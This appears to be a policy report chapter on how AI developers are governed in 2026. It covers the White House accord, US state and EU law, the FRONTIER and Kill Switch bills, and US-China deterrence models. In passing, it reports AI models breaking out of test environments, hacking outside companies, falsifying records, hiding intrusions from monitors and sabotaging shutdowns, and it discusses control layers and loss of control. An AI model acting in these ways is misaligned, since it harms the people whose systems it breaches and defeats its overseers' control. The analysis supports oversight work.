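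### The White House accord

President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". On 29 September, he and executives from six American companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The accord is meant to improve safety without slowing development, and it sets no limit on the pace of development.

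*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor should assess the controls. Finally, an independent committee of the board should receive reports from all three and make sure the company fixes any problems.

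In principle, the outer layers can catch what the inner ones miss. An auditor with a direct line to the board might have passed on the warning signs that OpenAI's staff saw before the July attack, but only if the auditor had looked for such problems. The accord lets each company choose its own auditor, and Business Standard notes that there is no common auditor or testing method. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to settle on shared standards, but until they do, two companies could pass their audits under very different ones.

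The accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. On 4 October, he announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Trump linked the force to the accord, but El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing in the material released by then that gave the group a role in enforcing the pledge.

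Officials from the group met the signatories on 3 December, just over nine weeks after the signing. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed at the meeting to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the same day to review compliance.

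In early December, most of this structure was still a plan. METR already works inside Anthropic, but the White House's statement doesn't say whether it counts as Anthropic's auditor, and names no auditor for any other company. A company that hires its auditor on the last permitted day will have at most a month of audit work to show the committee. The first meetings can confirm that the teams exist, but will probably reveal little about whether the controls work.

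### Who could hold a company to its word

| Promise | Does it depend on rivals? | Who could see a breach? | Who could enforce it? | What would a breach cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's promise to delay | Yes, on a clear lead or on every rival's safety | Staff, the board and, in part, outside reviewers | Anthropic's board | Reputation and perhaps staff |
| OpenAI's training pauses | No | OpenAI's staff | OpenAI's leaders | Little, since OpenAI set the terms |
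| METR's access to Anthropic | No | METR, almost immediately | Anthropic | A public complaint from METR |
| Amodei's shared speed limit, not yet agreed | Yes | Evaluators, if every company had them | A government, if it became law | Rivals would speed up again |
| White House accord | No | The auditor and the board committee | Each company's board | Criticism, or possibly a case by the Federal Trade Commission |

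The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has the clearest route to punishing a company for a false public promise. The FTC Act already prohibits deceptive business practices, so the agency doesn't need a law about AI. To prove deception, it has to show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers and affect their choices.

The agency has often used this power against companies that broke their own privacy promises. Facebook settled such a case in 2012 and accepted an order about how it handled people's data. In 2019, it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The power can work slowly, since the large penalty came only after a second round of violations. An AI company that broke a pledge for the first time might well get an order to behave better and no fine.

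Statements about what a company is doing now are the easiest to enforce. If a developer told customers that an auditor had approved its controls when no auditor had seen them, the FTC would have a strong case. It is much harder to prove that a company broke a promise that a committee "will aim to" meet. Anthropic likewise describes the targets in its safety roadmap as public goals, not hard commitments, and its promise to delay depends on its own belief about its lead.

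A company can also drop a promise openly. Anthropic published its new policy in February and explained the change, so later customers would find it hard to argue that the old version had deceived them. Its lawyers could also argue that someone choosing a coding assistant doesn't care whether the developer might pause training. The FTC can therefore do more about a company that lies about its precautions than about one that openly abandons them.

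Whether the FTC would act is also a political question. It has opened an industry-wide investigation of AI developers, Tom's Guide notes. But according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead that force for a president who wants companies to regulate themselves and has called warnings about AI a hoax. Because the FTC also enforces antitrust law, it could in principle pursue two companies for promising each other to slow down, as well as a single company for breaking a public promise to do so.

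For now, employees may be a stronger constraint than the agency. In a second essay on pacing, Amodei wrote that he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them. He says those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. If he is right, a company that drops a practice could lose people to a rival that keeps it. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the effect is usually good but doubts that recruits' answers are always sincere, since someone who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to praise its safety work. More basically, he objects that Anthropic is trying to set an example of careful development while racing to build superintelligence, which encourages its competitors to copy both.

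## Laws that require disclosure, incident reports and audits

Since January 2026, California law has required large AI developers to follow their own published safety rules. Under Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, the state's attorney general can act against such violations more directly than the FTC can, because the state doesn't need to prove that the company misled its customers. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. The European Union has had rules for general-purpose AI models since August 2025. Two bills in Congress would add further audits and emergency powers to stop a model, but neither had passed by early December 2026.

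### California and New York

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of the law, which defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A large frontier developer is one that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Only large developers face fines and the heaviest duties.

A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a model is dangerous, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risks of using its own models internally. When it deploys a new model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them.

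The company then has to follow its framework. If it makes an important change, it must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. But the company writes the framework itself, so California can punish it for breaking its commitments but not for committing to too little. This gives its lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording. A commitment to stop training at a stated level of capability could lead to a lawsuit, while a commitment to "consider appropriate measures" probably couldn't.

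The California and New York laws both cover models before release, which many earlier rules did not. Every three months, a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. California lets the developer set a different schedule if it is reasonable, but in New York the state has to agree to it. Both states exempt these summaries from public records laws, so the public does not see them.

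The size threshold may miss some important models. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 was about a third below the threshold and that DeepSeek V4 Pro was at less than a tenth of it. California's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of California's definitions. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, the original version allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. The final version lowered these limits to $1 million and $3 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. At the end of 2025, the leading developer was earning about $20 billion a year, or $1 million in less than half an hour.

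New York also makes large developers register and share the cost of the office that oversees them. A developer that doesn't file owes $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026). The office can also write detailed rules, which may be its more useful power because it could require more specific reports without waiting for the legislature.

SB 53 is a scaled-back version of SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models* notes that SB 53 does not require a kill switch or a fixed testing regime. SB 53 does protect whistleblowers, so the OpenBrain employee who leaks the safety memo in *AI 2027* might have had a legal way to raise the alarm months earlier.

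### Europe's rules

The EU AI Act requires developers who place general-purpose models on the European market to publish a summary of their training data and keep technical documents for regulators. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test for serious risks, reduce them, secure the model and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk.

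A Code of Practice published in July 2025 gives developers a way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Under the code, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and between two and 15 days to report other serious incidents, depending on the harm.

The European Commission has stronger powers than either American state. It can demand documents, test a model itself and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million. But the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions, so these powers are weakest at the stage when most of the 2026 breaches happened.

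The table compares these laws with the two federal bills as their sponsors introduced them in July 2026.

| Law or bill | Who is covered | Deadline for reporting an incident | Internal use | Who may inspect | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force | Over 10²⁶ operations; main duties only above $500 million revenue | 15 days | Quarterly summaries to the state | No special inspection right | $1 million per violation |
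| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same as SB 53 | 72 hours | Quarterly summaries to the state | No special inspection right | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and code | Models on the EU market; extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | 2 to 15 days | Mostly outside the Act before release | The Commission | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million |
| FRONTIER Act, bill | Over 10²⁶ operations; more duties for bigger companies | 72 hours | Summaries and outside assessment | Auditors and licensed assessors | $10 million a day, and prison, for defying an emergency order |
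| AI Kill Switch Act, bill | Systems that took over $100 million of computing, with $500 million revenue | 15 days | Unclear | Department of Homeland Security | $20 million a day for defying an order |

### Two kinds of audit in the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). They introduced a narrower bill on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees and lists no further action as of September.

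The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require much of what California requires. It would set national deadlines and create an under secretary of commerce for AI security to receive the reports. It would also set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, making it harder for a company to comply by promising almost nothing.

Its main addition is outside checking. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need an annual compliance audit to check whether it had followed its framework. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need a licensed body, called an independent verification organisation, to judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards were good enough.

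The difference matters because a company can follow a weak plan perfectly. The yearly review in Anthropic's policy checks only compliance. Under the bill, the licensed assessor would see unredacted records, including those on internal use, and would report at least every six months. It would send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't hold back a bad one. If new evidence overturned an earlier favourable finding, the assessor would have seven days to say so.

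However, the assessor would have to apply a loose standard. Under the bill, risk is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest assessors could disagree widely because they would have to weigh, for example, faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic.

To keep auditors independent, the bill would bar a developer from hiring an annual auditor if either had a financial interest in the other, and from making payment depend on the result. METR would seem to qualify, but Accenture might not because of its joint business with Anthropic. The bill doesn't define a financial interest. Licensed assessors would be immune from almost all lawsuits if a model they had approved caused a catastrophe. Immunity could persuade more organisations to do the work, but it would remove one reason to do it carefully, though they could still lose their licence.

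As proposed in 2025, California's SB 813 would have had the state recognise private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 would have made AI auditors register with a state agency and let people report auditors' misconduct. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits, which SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not, but companies have until 2028 to comply.

Federal assessments would also take time to start. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write licensing rules, and companies would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire an assessor. The deadline could therefore fall about 18 months after the bill became law, or later if licensing was slow.

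### Power to stop a model

The FRONTIER Act would also let the secretary of commerce suspend a model, including one that a company used only internally. The procedure has several steps:

- The secretary makes a preliminary decision that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there isn't time.
- A provisional order takes effect immediately and lasts up to 45 days. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days to decide the case.
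- A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it with new findings, and the developer can challenge it in a federal court in Washington.

An assessor that found such a risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours. In *AI 2027*, this could have taken the decision about Agent-4 away from a committee that included OpenBrain executives. But the secretary works for the president, who in that scenario has sided with the company.

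The law sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. The July attack on Hugging Face would not clearly have met it. An agent that can break into one company might be able to do far more damage elsewhere, but the secretary would need evidence of that.

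Developers have a reason to like this part of the bill, because it would become the only way for the federal government to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* describes a restriction imposed without such a procedure. In June, the government used export controls to ban foreigners from using Anthropic's models, and customers got access back only on 1 July. The FRONTIER Act would have given Anthropic a hearing and a deadline, at least if the government had acted on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

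### What would happen to the state laws

Under federal preemption, a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The July bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers about catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. States could still protect children, set rules for their own agencies and regulate how businesses use AI.

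The bill's preemption would act as a ceiling, so states couldn't demand more than Congress had. It would also cover developers too small to have any duties under the federal Act. The bill sets no separate start date for preemption, so state rules might stop applying as soon as it became law. Developers would then have up to a year to publish a federal framework, and the government would have 180 days to set up incident reporting. For several months, a developer might not have to report a dangerous incident to either a state or the federal government.

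State attorneys general could choose to receive reports and sue under the federal law. But if the US attorney general sued over the same violations, the state's case would pause until the federal one ended. An administration that preferred self-regulation could use a slow federal case to delay a faster state one.

In November, Trahan was rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. The federal law would then set a minimum standard instead of a maximum, so New York could keep a shorter deadline and Illinois a stricter audit. The revision would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

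That last addition would let officials see how far a company had automated its research, which they can't tell from its released products. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

### A breach during a test

In a hypothetical case, a large developer is testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model that meets every size threshold above. The model gets out of the test environment, breaks into an outside company and reads a few hundred customer records. Nobody is hurt, and the clean-up costs $2 million. The developer discovers the breach at noon on 1 March 2027. In this scenario, both federal bills have become law as introduced, their reporting systems are working, and the state laws have somehow escaped preemption.

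| Law or bill | Is a report due? | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No, unless the model also deceived its developer in a way that showed much greater danger | California's Office of Emergency Services | 16 March, if due |
| RAISE Act | No, with the same exception | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 4 March, if due |
| EU AI Act and code | Probably not, while the model is still in development | The EU's AI Office | 6 March, if due |
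| FRONTIER Act | Yes, if this counts as loss of control | The under secretary of commerce | 4 March |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No | Department of Homeland Security | – |

California and New York both define a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's parameters or loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but this breach is far below that level. New York's reporting deadline is one-fifth as long as California's, but neither applies to this breach.

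The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Deception during a test designed to provoke deception doesn't count. A model that hid its break-in from the monitors during a hacking test might trigger a report, because hacking tests aren't designed to provoke deception. The developer would also have to conclude that the behaviour showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The small falsifications that reviewers found in the records of OpenAI's July attack might not have qualified.

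If the breach had shut down a hospital's computers and injured one patient, both states would require a report. The duty to report therefore depends on luck, since the same model might breach a hospital or a shop. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because they reveal faults before anyone is killed. California's rule leaves out most of the near misses that other developers could learn from.

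The FRONTIER Act removes the injury condition, which makes it the only one of the five likely to require a report here. It doesn't define loss of control, but a model that escapes a sealed environment seems to qualify. Anthropic's breaches are harder to classify, because the company had told its models to attack and had left internet access open by mistake. A lawyer could argue that the models followed their instructions but attacked the wrong target. The Commerce Department could settle this in its rules, and a company would have good reason to ask about it before its first incident.

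### Why the testing exclusion matters

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large AI providers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. Homeland Security could order a company to use that ability, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican.

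The bill looks broader than the state laws because it counts concealment, sabotage of a shutdown and loss of control as incidents even if nobody is hurt. But it excludes those that happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. Tom's Hardware concluded that a breach identical to the July one wouldn't appear to trigger the emergency power.

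Lawmakers have a sensible reason to exclude behavior that testers provoke from reporting requirements. Testers try to make models sabotage shutdowns and conceal their actions, and may succeed hundreds of times in a week. If each success required a federal report, officials would receive more reports than they could handle, and companies might test less.

The exclusion depends on what the developer was doing when the incident began, regardless of where the damage happened. If an agent steals a company's records, the company suffers the same harm whether or not the agent was being tested. The bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so the term could cover almost any planned experiment. It therefore wouldn't help much if lawyers argued that an escaped model is no longer in the "controlled environment" that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires. Congress could instead exempt only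 what stays inside the test environment. Testers could still provoke bad behaviour freely, but the exemption would end when a model reached someone else's computer.

A second gap would remain because the bill covers only companies that offer a technology to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. An unreleased model earns nothing, so a developer could claim that the bill doesn't apply to that model, even if the developer sells others. Open-weight models may also fall outside the bill, because a developer can't switch off copies running on other people's hardware.

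None of the American laws or bills would require a developer to notify a company whose systems its model broke into, so they would have done little for the operators of Australia's Medicare portal. If the FRONTIER Act had applied, OpenAI would have had to report to the US government by 15 August at the latest, 26 days before it emailed the Australian government, but American officials would then have had to decide whether to pass the report on. These measures also wouldn't require a developer to warn rivals whose tests might have the same fault.

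Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists two other bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would let people sue the developers or operators of AI agents over hacking. Victims who can sue have more influence than those who can only hope to be notified, but they first have to learn who hacked them.

### What a Democratic Congress can do

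In November's elections, Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Unfinished bills expire when the new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors of both bills will have to reintroduce them.

Democrats will be able to pass a bill in the House without Republican votes. In the Senate, ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes, so they need four Republicans. President Trump can then veto the bill. Overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators if everyone voted. A rewritten FRONTIER Act that had lost Obernolte's support would be unlikely to get those votes. A stronger bill could therefore fail to become law before 2029.

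Some Republicans want rules for AI. Moran will help lead a new House caucus on AI safety with more than two dozen members from both parties. Lau and colleagues report that the caucus plans to investigate serious AI failures quickly and advise Congress. The FRONTIER Act has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring.

The majorities in Congress can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without anyone's signature. Democrats have said they will look at how AI companies disclose safety incidents. A committee could demand internal emails showing when a company's staff first learned of a breach. No current state law lets the public see those emails. Congress can't on its own order a company to stop a test, but executives who expect questions under oath have a reason to notify victims sooner.

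States may act faster. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have gained full control of six more states. Each new state law strengthens the industry's case for a single federal rule, but it also adds a protection that Democrats in Congress would be reluctant to override.

### Objections from competition

Supporters of light regulation argue that safety rules would help China overtake the United States. This argument has some merit. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, DeepSeek V4 Pro used too little computing power to meet the American thresholds and fell just short of Europe's lower default threshold. Leading American developers would bear compliance costs that one of the main developers trailing them avoided.

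Gilad Abiri's essay *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that each country sacrifices regulation out of fear of the other and gains very little. AI capabilities spread so quickly that a lead lasts months, while the weaker safeguards may last for years. The essay cites a measure on which the gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. It also argues that clear rules can encourage investment and that unsafe AI weakens the country that builds it, for instance by making biological weapons easier to obtain.

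The point about short leads also supports the opposite conclusion, because a delay of a few months matters more when the lead is only a few months. The effect of a law therefore depends on how long a delay it causes. Writing a framework, filing four summaries a year and giving an auditor access to records should take a company with thousands of staff very little time. Constant monitoring is a bigger burden, as OpenAI found. A 90-day emergency order could erase a lead over another American company, though probably not one of seven or eight months over China.

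Rules that bind all American developers would also reduce the cost, as in the earlier example of ten firms, but American statutes cannot bind a developer that works and sells only abroad.

### Conflicting rules and large companies

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want a national standard to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). The law firm Wiley describes New York's 72-hour deadline as part of "another unique state standard" (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

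So far the conflict is small. A company that reports within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day limit. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the final text may ease compliance across states. Both laws also let regulators accept a federal incident report if the federal standard is at least as strict. The complaint would become stronger if 10 or 20 states wrote different definitions. Trahan's floor wouldn't solve that, because states could still add requirements.

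The direct effect of these laws is mostly to favour smaller companies, although critics also expect regulation to favour large companies that can afford lawyers. A start-up that trains a frontier model must publish basic information and report critical incidents, but it is exempt from the framework, the quarterly summaries and the fines until its revenue passes $500 million. Large companies could gain more from preemption. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes opponents who called the June draft "a giveaway to the AI industry" because it would have blocked state laws.

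### Does disclosure change behaviour?

Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compares SB 53 with ten principles for governing AI and finds only partial or vague agreement. It questions whether a law built on disclosure can deal with catastrophic risk. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* sets out the case that starting with disclosure gives lawmakers the evidence they need to write better rules later.

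California's evidence is mostly not public yet. The first public summary of incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It will combine reports and leave out names, so readers may learn how many incidents there were but not which companies were involved. New York's first summary is due a year later. Because the definition of an incident is narrow, a low number wouldn't show that little had gone wrong.

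One early dispute shows the weakness of letting companies write their own rules. In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required. OpenAI denied this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and the requirement didn't apply to that model. A regulator with power to set minimum standards could have required clearer wording in advance.

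Public scoring of AI developers has had mixed results. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, rates how much developers disclose. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 the following May, after the researchers asked companies for more information. By December 2025 it had fallen to about 41. The researchers had changed the questions and the companies scored, which may explain part of the drop. Still, the lower score suggests that voluntary disclosure can decline, which is an argument for requiring it by law. The index measures only what companies publish, so it can't show whether their models became safer.

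The benefits of disclosure are uncertain even in a familiar example, restaurant hygiene grades. After Los Angeles County made restaurants display grades in 1998, the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20 percent. In a 2019 reanalysis, Daniel Ho and colleagues found no clear effect and linked the apparent improvement to an earlier salmonella outbreak.

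If the grades did work, it was because diners could see them and go elsewhere. SB 53's frameworks and model reports are public, so customers can compare them. But information about incidents and internal use, which is the most likely to embarrass a company, goes to a state office that keeps it confidential and has no power under the law to halt a test.

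## Deterrence, an incident channel and verification between the United States and China

An American law can slow every developer in the United States, but it has no force over one that works and sells only in China. A government can try to influence a rival's AI projects by threatening them or reaching an agreement about them. Researchers have worked out the threats in some detail, and Washington and Beijing have made a cautious start on agreements. Both approaches depend heavily on whether each government can find out what the other is building.

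### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer. By superintelligence they mean AI that surpasses people in nearly every field, whereas the Trump administration uses the term for AI in general. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before letting the rival turn a lead into lasting dominance. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither side launches nuclear weapons because the other could still strike back.

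Under MAIM, a government threatens to wreck a rival's AI project before it succeeds, unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack. The government might begin by secretly interfering with a training run, then launch open cyberattacks and finally bomb data centres. If both governments expect this, neither gains much by trying for dominance. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

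Hendrycks and his co-authors want the threat of sabotage to be predictable and to escalate gradually, so that governments are warned before a war starts. This works only if each government can see what the other is building, both recognise what would trigger an attack, and any attack stays limited. Critics dispute whether each of these conditions can be met.

### Seeing the rival's project

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes two ways to misread a rival. American officials might see China stockpiling chips, conclude that it is racing ahead and sabotage what turns out to be a national cloud computing service. Or they might not notice a new type of model until it is too late. Chips and data centres are the easiest to watch, but progress also comes from better algorithms. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior officials of both the Biden and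 Trump administrations in January 2025.

Spying on a rival's AI progress can also create tension by itself. A spy who can measure that progress can often steal the model too, as China's spies do in the *AI 2027* scenario, so a government that catches one will probably assume the goal was theft.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal. That is partly right, because governments will spy on each other anyway. But under MAIM they would also attack based on what they find, so a mistake would do more harm. One practical advantage of the proposal is that the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide easily underground.

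Hendrycks and Khoja also expect the threat of sabotage to push rivals into accepting inspections. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) calls this circular, because a government needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but needs a believable threat to get the inspections. It could instead threaten targets that are easier to find, such as ordinary data centres or assets unrelated to AI, but the other side would have good reason to resist that as blackmail.

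### Agreeing on a red line

Hendrycks and his co-authors propose an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AIs does AI research without people, as the main trigger. MIRI thinks this trigger comes too late and is too vague. AI's contribution to research grows a little with every model, so a developer could approach full automation in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. MIRI adds that a recursion might move too fast for a rival to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years before a recursion produces superintelligence.

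They add that a vague red line can still work. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. The generals have never specified how destructive it would have to be, but no rival has taken down the American power grid.

The comparison with a national blackout is less reassuring than it sounds, because the United States and China might not agree on whether automated research had happened. Everyone would notice a blackout, so the only ambiguity is how the United States would respond.

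MIRI would draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, because outsiders can monitor both. This has a serious drawback, because governments would be stopping advanced AI development altogether, delaying useful and harmless systems along with the dangerous ones.

### When sabotage only causes delay

MIRI also doubts that sabotage would stop a determined state. Developers save copies of a model during training and can return to the last good one. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In role-playing exercises that MIRI describes, American and Chinese teams often secretly sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued at a slower pace.

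Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, raise a more basic problem. A state loses its AI project whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and is attacked, so it might as well continue the project.

Suppose a project costs 10 and is worth 100 if it succeeds, and a rival's sabotage works 80 percent of the time. Trying is still worth 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 on average, compared with 0 for giving up. Sabotage would deter the project only if it worked more than 90 percent of the time. If it is less reliable than that, the rival would have to threaten something besides the project, and attacks on other assets are more likely to lead to war.

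Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat is useful even against a state that keeps going, because that state has to spend heavily on protecting its project. If protection raised the cost in the example from 10 to 30, trying would no longer be worthwhile. They also think a state that ignores repeated warnings shows its intentions, which would justify stronger action.

This reply relies on AI projects being expensive to fortify, which is in some tension with MAIM's recommendation that states avoid fortifying them in ways that look like a drastic escalation. A well-protected data centre would also take a more violent attack to destroy.

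Nuclear deterrence has a clearer starting point because, as Wildeford notes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a nuclear attack is an obvious red line. Hendrycks and Khoja consider the comparison unfair because MAIM relies on prevention and doesn't need a state to prove who attacked it. But if each government expects a preventive attack when it gets close to AI dominance, each has a reason to strike before then. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models.

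Some researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, would rather make losing the race less disastrous. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the United States resilient enough to deter conflict without disrupting its own technological progress. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance. A government that expects to keep its independence even if a rival takes the lead has less reason to bomb the rival's data centres. Neither approach would do much about an AI that escaped its developer's control.

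### Why a shared catastrophe may not stop the race

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives three reasons for the United States not to race: it might lose, it might start a war, or people everywhere might lose control of AI. The first two risks are familiar from earlier arms races, but AI makes them harder to manage because nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles. In a crisis, two governments could therefore each expect to win. A race might also tempt a weaker nuclear power to automate its decision to launch, for which the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent.

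*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) explains why the third danger might not make both sides careful, even though it threatens the winner too. Tan's model, which first appeared in December 2025, follows two players over time, but a single decision is enough to show the main point.

Deploying the first general AI costs I and works with probability p. If it works, the state that deployed it gets a prize V and the other state gets nothing. If it fails, both suffer a loss D. A state that is sure its rival will deploy compares two values:

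- going first: pV − (1 − p)D − I
- letting the rival go first: −(1 − p)D

The expected loss from a disaster is the same whether a state goes first or second, so the state goes first whenever pV > I, however large D is. With p = 0.5, V = 100, I = 10 and D = 200, going first is worth −60 and going second is worth −100. Both states would prefer that nobody deployed, which is worth 0 to each, but each would rather go first than second.

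Tan calls the conditions under which this happens the "suicide region". In the example, it covers every prize between 20 and 220. Doubling the loss from a disaster to 400 raises the upper limit to 420, because a worse disaster makes deployment a worse idea without making waiting any safer. Tan therefore expects that smaller disasters won't be effective warnings. The breaches of 2026 fit that expectation so far. They led to short pauses at AI companies, but neither the US nor the Chinese government has announced a limit on the pace of development.

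Tan suggests two remedies. One makes whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for 2D, the combined loss of both players. This is easier to imagine for companies than for states, since no court could collect such a sum from a nuclear power, and nobody could collect it after an existential disaster. The other is to share the prize, as in the windfall pledge. In the example, if the winner gave up 40 percent of the prize, going first and going second would both be worth −80, so neither player would have a reason to hurry.

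The result depends heavily on the assumption that the rival will deploy. If the rival waits, a state in the example gets 0 by waiting too and −60 by deploying alone, so it waits. Tan describes a race already under way and contrasts it with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states decide before the race starts and can settle on restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites other researchers who see AI competition as a trust dilemma, in which states would hold back if they could trust each other to do the same.

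With the same payoffs, two states may race or wait depending on what each believes about the other, so verification is valuable. Observing a rival likewise supports restraint between the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But Tan warns that although verification slows a race while the technology is developing, it can cause instability near the end, when one side might break out with a final dash. Sharing the prize would make that dash less attractive.

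### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

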